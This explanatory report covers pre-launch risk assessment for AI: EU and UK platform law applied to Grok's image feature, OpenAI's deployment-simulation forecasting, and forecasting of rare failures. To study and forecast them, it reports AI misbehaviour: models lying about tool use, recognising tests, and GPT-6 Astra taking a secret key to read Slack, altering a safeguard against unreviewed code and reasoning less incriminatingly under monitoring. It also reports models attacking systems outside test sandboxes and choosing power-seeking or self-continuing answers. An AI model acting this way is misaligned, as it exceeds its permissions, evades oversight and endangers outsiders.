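Two European laws required X to assess some changes before releasing them. One is the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess their risks every year, and also before they deploy functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The European Commission says platforms must send it the completed reports without undue delay. A platform can launch without waiting for the Commission to approve its report, so the law relies on the company to recognise a risky launch and assess it honestly.

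Britain's Online Safety Act has a lower threshold. The part titled *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services* requires a new assessment of illegal content before "any significant change" to a service's design or operation. Under Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles*, a minor change on a large service can be significant, but very minor or routine changes do not count. New functions usually count, as do changes that materially affect children.

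The photo feature seems to meet both tests, but the July code change is a harder case. xAI's engineers probably thought it was routine, and its effect became clear only once it was live. A company that decides whether to assess a change by how large it looks can easily skip a change to a few lines of instructions. Ofcom's test is better because it is based on the likely effect on users, but the company still has to predict that effect.

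Other laws apply to the model's developer rather than the platform. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It also requires a developer to publish a report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours.

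The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. If developers of the most capable models sign its safety chapter, they agree to assess those models before putting them on the European market through any channel.

| Rules | Who has the duty | What triggers an assessment or report before launch | July 2025 code change | Photo feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms | A function likely to have a critical impact on the platform's risks | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
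| Online Safety Act | Services where users share content | A significant change to the service | Arguable | Covered |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Before the law took effect | Launched three days before the law took effect |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A frontier model's release | Before the law takes effect | Before the law takes effect |
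| EU code of practice | Developers who sign | Putting a highly capable model on the EU market | Probably not covered by itself | Probably not covered by itself |

Even if SB 53 had applied in time, it would have been a poor fit. It mainly covers catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A sexualised image of one person seriously harms that person but falls far below this threshold, and millions of separate images do not make a single catastrophic incident. The voluntary US review set up in June 2026 has a similar limit because it selects models by their hacking ability.

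Laws on model developers work better for a danger that is present wherever people use the model, such as help with making a weapon. If a feature is dangerous because of its audience, laws on platforms can cover it even when it runs on an old model. A company could comply with one kind of law and still violate the other.

### The same image on X and in the Grok app

British law treats the same model differently depending on the channel. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers services where users share content, services that search multiple websites or databases, and services that publish pornography. The Act does not regulate a private chatbot that does none of these. Its duties on illegal content apply when X users share an image on the network, but generally not when someone makes the image in the standalone Grok app without searching the web or sharing it with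 other users there.

Ofcom therefore could not investigate whether the standalone app created illegal images. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a separate investigation of X and xAI. It covers how they developed and deployed Grok, whether they processed personal data lawfully, and whether they had safeguards against harmful images. Data-protection law is better suited to addressing harm to non-users, because people have rights over their personal data even if they never open the app.

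### The investigations of X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to Ofcom (2026). X replied by the deadline and restricted the photo feature to paying users the same day. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and X added the technical limits two days later. Ofcom's intervention probably helped bring about these changes, but the timing doesn't prove that it caused them, because public anger and other governments were also putting pressure on X.

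Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If a serious breach continues, it can also ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that Ofcom planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March. By then, X had restricted the feature. Investigators can't run an earlier version of a hosted feature unless the company restores it, whereas they can still run an old copy of an open-weight model. To learn what X had tested before 29 December, Ofcom needs the company's records, which it has demanded through legally binding requests.

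On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and set aside the duties to protect children from pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that unverified accounts could see some age-restricted pornography on X, and that X fixed this immediately. The problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom made no findings on the duties it set aside, and the investigation was still open in early December.

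The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says one question is whether X assessed Grok's functions and submitted a report before deploying them. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* notes that opening a case does not prejudge the result. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December.

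Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. Vergnolle argues that the law covers Grok even if X argues that it is a separate service, because Grok is either part of X or a related system, and the law covers both. In one of the reports, X also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item". If a platform can leave out an integrated chatbot, the duty to assess risks before launch has little effect, because the riskiest new function may never be assessed.

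The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people in photos took effect the same week Vergnolle's article appeared. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or just had to enforce the ones it had. Enforcement would probably have been enough for the photo feature on X, which existing law covered, but it would not have closed the gap in British law for the standalone app. Since 6 February 2026, however, it has been a crime in Britain to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. This applies to the user whether the image comes from X, the app or a downloaded model.

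## Replaying past conversations to predict a launch

Grok's old instructions caused trouble in July 2025 when people tagged the bot in extremist threads. X had many such threads from before the update. If xAI had run the new code on a sample of them and read the replies before posting any, it would probably have found the fault. OpenAI uses a method of this kind, called deployment simulation, which it described publicly in June 2026. The company has an unreleased model respond to past conversations to estimate how it will behave after launch.

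### How the simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps.

1. Sample past conversations. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. Regenerate the next reply. The unreleased model answers the chosen message, in conditions as close as possible to the live service.
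3. Look for new faults. An automated system searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Estimate rates. The developer adds any new faults to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each fault, and counts. If 25 of 100,000 simulated replies contain hateful content, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
5. Check after launch. The same graders read a sample of real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the real rates with the forecasts.

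A prediction made by replaying past conversations can be checked after launch, which is unusual for a pre-launch test. A score of 96% on a set of difficult prompts, for example, doesn't predict how often a fault will occur in ordinary use, so it can't be compared with the rate seen after launch.

Like a canary release, a simulation uses ordinary conversations, but no user sees the new model's replies. For example, OpenAI could have run old chats through the April 2025 GPT-4o update and graded the replies for flattery, without asking users whether they liked them.

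The drawback is that the simulation stops after one new reply, so no user reacts to it, and the old model wrote all the earlier replies in the conversation. OpenAI tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. Even so, testing a single reply would probably understate a fault that builds up over a long chat, as Bing's hostility did.

### Forecasts for four GPT-5 releases

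The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content, encouraging emotional dependence and lying about tool use, and used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader.

The simulation was compared with OpenAI's set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine kinds of disallowed content across three launches, for a total of 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

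Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Every model had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, so they predicted no change, which counted as a miss. Being unable to detect a change is a real weakness in a test set. But without those three cases, the difficult prompts would have been right seven times out of ten, against nine out of ten for the replayed conversations, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

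A developer also doesn't know before launch which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

The simulation also forecasts rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

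| Misbehaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it had reason to doubt | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

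The forecast for lying about tools would have been very useful, because it correctly predicted a threefold increase. But the last three forecasts would have led a developer to expect improvements where the model got worse.

The researchers also compared the simulation with a simple forecast that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It beat the simple forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the other nine, it was closer in only three, because it often predicted changes that didn't happen.

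The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. That forecast was 21 times too low, whereas a forecast of no change would have been about three times too low.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own users. The prompts matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors remained. The researchers estimate that the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 if the set-up had been perfectly realistic. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live service, and say they have since fixed this. Anthropic's evaluations missed the routing fault of August 2025 for a similar reason.

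The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when people were already using GPT-5.4 but nobody on the team had looked at the results. Later they corrected two errors, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the launch, did not beat the difficult prompts by a statistically significant margin, although with only nine categories, the test could detect only a large difference.

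There is less evidence on how well the method finds new faults. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers showed afterwards that their automated search would have caught it before release. But it was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during the period, and it was an easy case because it was fairly common.

### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

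Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make its results look too good. To measure this in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it.

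| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of the model judges the conversation to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 0.84% to 76% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests |

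The near-100% figure measures how well GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked. It doesn't mean the model was thinking about whether it was being tested every time. Many tests are easy to recognise because they contain exam-style questions or ask for a file called solution.py. The 5% of real conversations that the model mistook for tests came mostly from people trying out its abilities or getting help with schoolwork.

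Simulated conversations avoid these clues because real people wrote the prompts for their own purposes. This may be the method's clearest advantage over traditional tests. The difference is large, whether or not the forecasts were accurate.

### Products without suitable logs

A developer can use replay only if it has past conversations that resemble the ones it wants to predict. The main study left out API and ChatGPT Enterprise traffic, Codex, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Its results therefore apply best to ordinary ChatGPT conversations and are much weaker evidence about, for example, a bank's customer-service bot that runs on the same model with its own system prompt.

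Some developers have no past conversations to replay. Meta had none from Galactica before it launched the demo. Developers of open-weight models and of on-device features such as Apple's notification summaries usually have few or none, though a hosted preview of an open model could supply some. Providers also can't replay conversations from API customers with zero-data-retention agreements, but those customers could run a simulation on their own records.

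Even good logs can lag behind changes in a product. If a new model can book flights, people will ask it to, but few old conversations will contain such requests. Misbehaviour rates also changed from week to week even with the same model. In the typical category, this weekly variation was larger than the change from one release to the next, although edits to the system prompt may explain part of the weekly variation. The researchers concluded that using only the most recent conversations might improve the forecasts.

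A public collection of conversations called WildChat could partly fill the gap. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 if they agreed to the publication of their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 of these conversations. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time.

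That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, especially since WildChat isn't a very rich sample. About two-thirds of its conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*). Predictions from WildChat were worst for six kinds of misbehaviour that are most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. By one measure, errors for these were about 37 times as large as in the other categories.

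Outside researchers also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which can reveal whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models. The rankings may also agree only because both methods mostly measure common faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the rare dangerous behaviour Petri is meant to find.

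### Agents and simulated tools

An agent's next step depends on much more than the conversation. In a single task, a programming agent may read files, run tests and send network requests hundreds of times, and the files have probably changed by the time of the replay. An unreleased model connected to the live systems could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools by writing a response to each command the agent sends. They gave this simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier commands and responses, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees.

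To measure realism, the researchers showed another model, the judge, a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all the extra information. Random guessing would give 50%. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might be better at telling the two versions apart.

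OpenAI used the method on a larger model, GPT-6 Astra, before releasing it in September. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

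Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol received 73. The difference is too large to be chance. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code so that it could try to deploy such code. Astra did get more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

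Neither model received a level 4 flag, which marks an action that is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, such actions could still occur in up to about one task in 18,000.

Astra may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. Its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags, but this check can exclude only the suspicions that a model wrote down. Astra also often writes shorter reasoning than Sol, and OpenAI found it less likely to include incriminating information there. The monitor relied on that reasoning, so Astra may have had fewer flags partly because its misbehaviour was harder to see.

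OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about use inside the company. Its engineers' tasks are a poor sample of what the public would ask Astra to do. A judge picked the simulated version as the real one only 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was somewhat less convincing than the earlier one.

Simulated tools are also useful for testing situations that would be too dangerous to try for real. The system card reports that the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which another model imitated the whole internet. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out that access. Astra often considered that the internet might be fake, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its choices.

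*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Anthropic and Axios, 2026) reports that tests of AI models reached outside systems in 2026, in some cases before release. A model can therefore affect outsiders before its developer has opened any release channel. In October, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use and possibly easier for a model to recognise. Better simulated tools would help with both problems.

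### Failures too rare to replay

A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. A developer would need to replay about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At a billion conversations a day, the fault would occur about 100 times a day.

In practice, the limit is much higher than one in 10 million. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Discovering an unknown fault takes more examples than counting a known one. When the team audited 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, it assumed it would notice any new fault that appeared at least ten times. It could therefore rule out only new faults more common than about one in 35,000, a rate that would produce roughly 28,000 cases in a day of a billion replies.

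The forecasting method that Jones and colleagues published in 2025 can reach rarer failures. The straight line that they fitted to the riskiest test prompts has the formula

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here p is the chance that a prompt produces the harmful answer on one try, ψ = −log(−log p) is the prompt's score, and 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.

Under the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the highest score by about the same amount, which is the same as multiplying −log p by a fixed fraction. In the invented example below, that fraction is two-thirds, so the riskiest prompt's chance rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, then to about 10⁻²·⁷ and 10⁻¹·⁸.

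| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one works on a single try | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If the developer had tried each of the 1,000 prompts once, it would almost certainly have seen no failures. Based on the trend, someone among a million users could have a prompt that produces a failure after a few tries.

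Measuring a one-in-a-million chance by trial and error would take millions of attempts. In most experiments, the researchers instead chose one specific harmful answer and calculated its probability from the model's probabilities for each word. This is fast, but it misses answers that give the same information in different wording. They therefore ran a smaller experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each prompt 100 to 500 times, and the trend still held fairly well.

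The main experiments covered instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

The researchers also tested behaviour that no attacker had asked for. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then forecast how likely the model would be, under the worst of these prompts, to choose answers that increased its power or kept it running. The forecasts were off by five percentage points on average, but the questions were artificial and multiple-choice, and a model may act differently in real work.

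The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, but going from a thousand prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the trend continues that far. The line is also fitted to only ten scores, so one unusual prompt could noticeably change the forecast. Attackers change prompts that fail, so the test prompts may not represent later ones.

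A developer could combine the two methods by replaying the riskiest past conversations hundreds of times each and extending the trend. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use, and Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate for it. Neither approach would predict a failure that depends on something missing from the old conversations, such as a new tool or a jailbreak invented after the launch.
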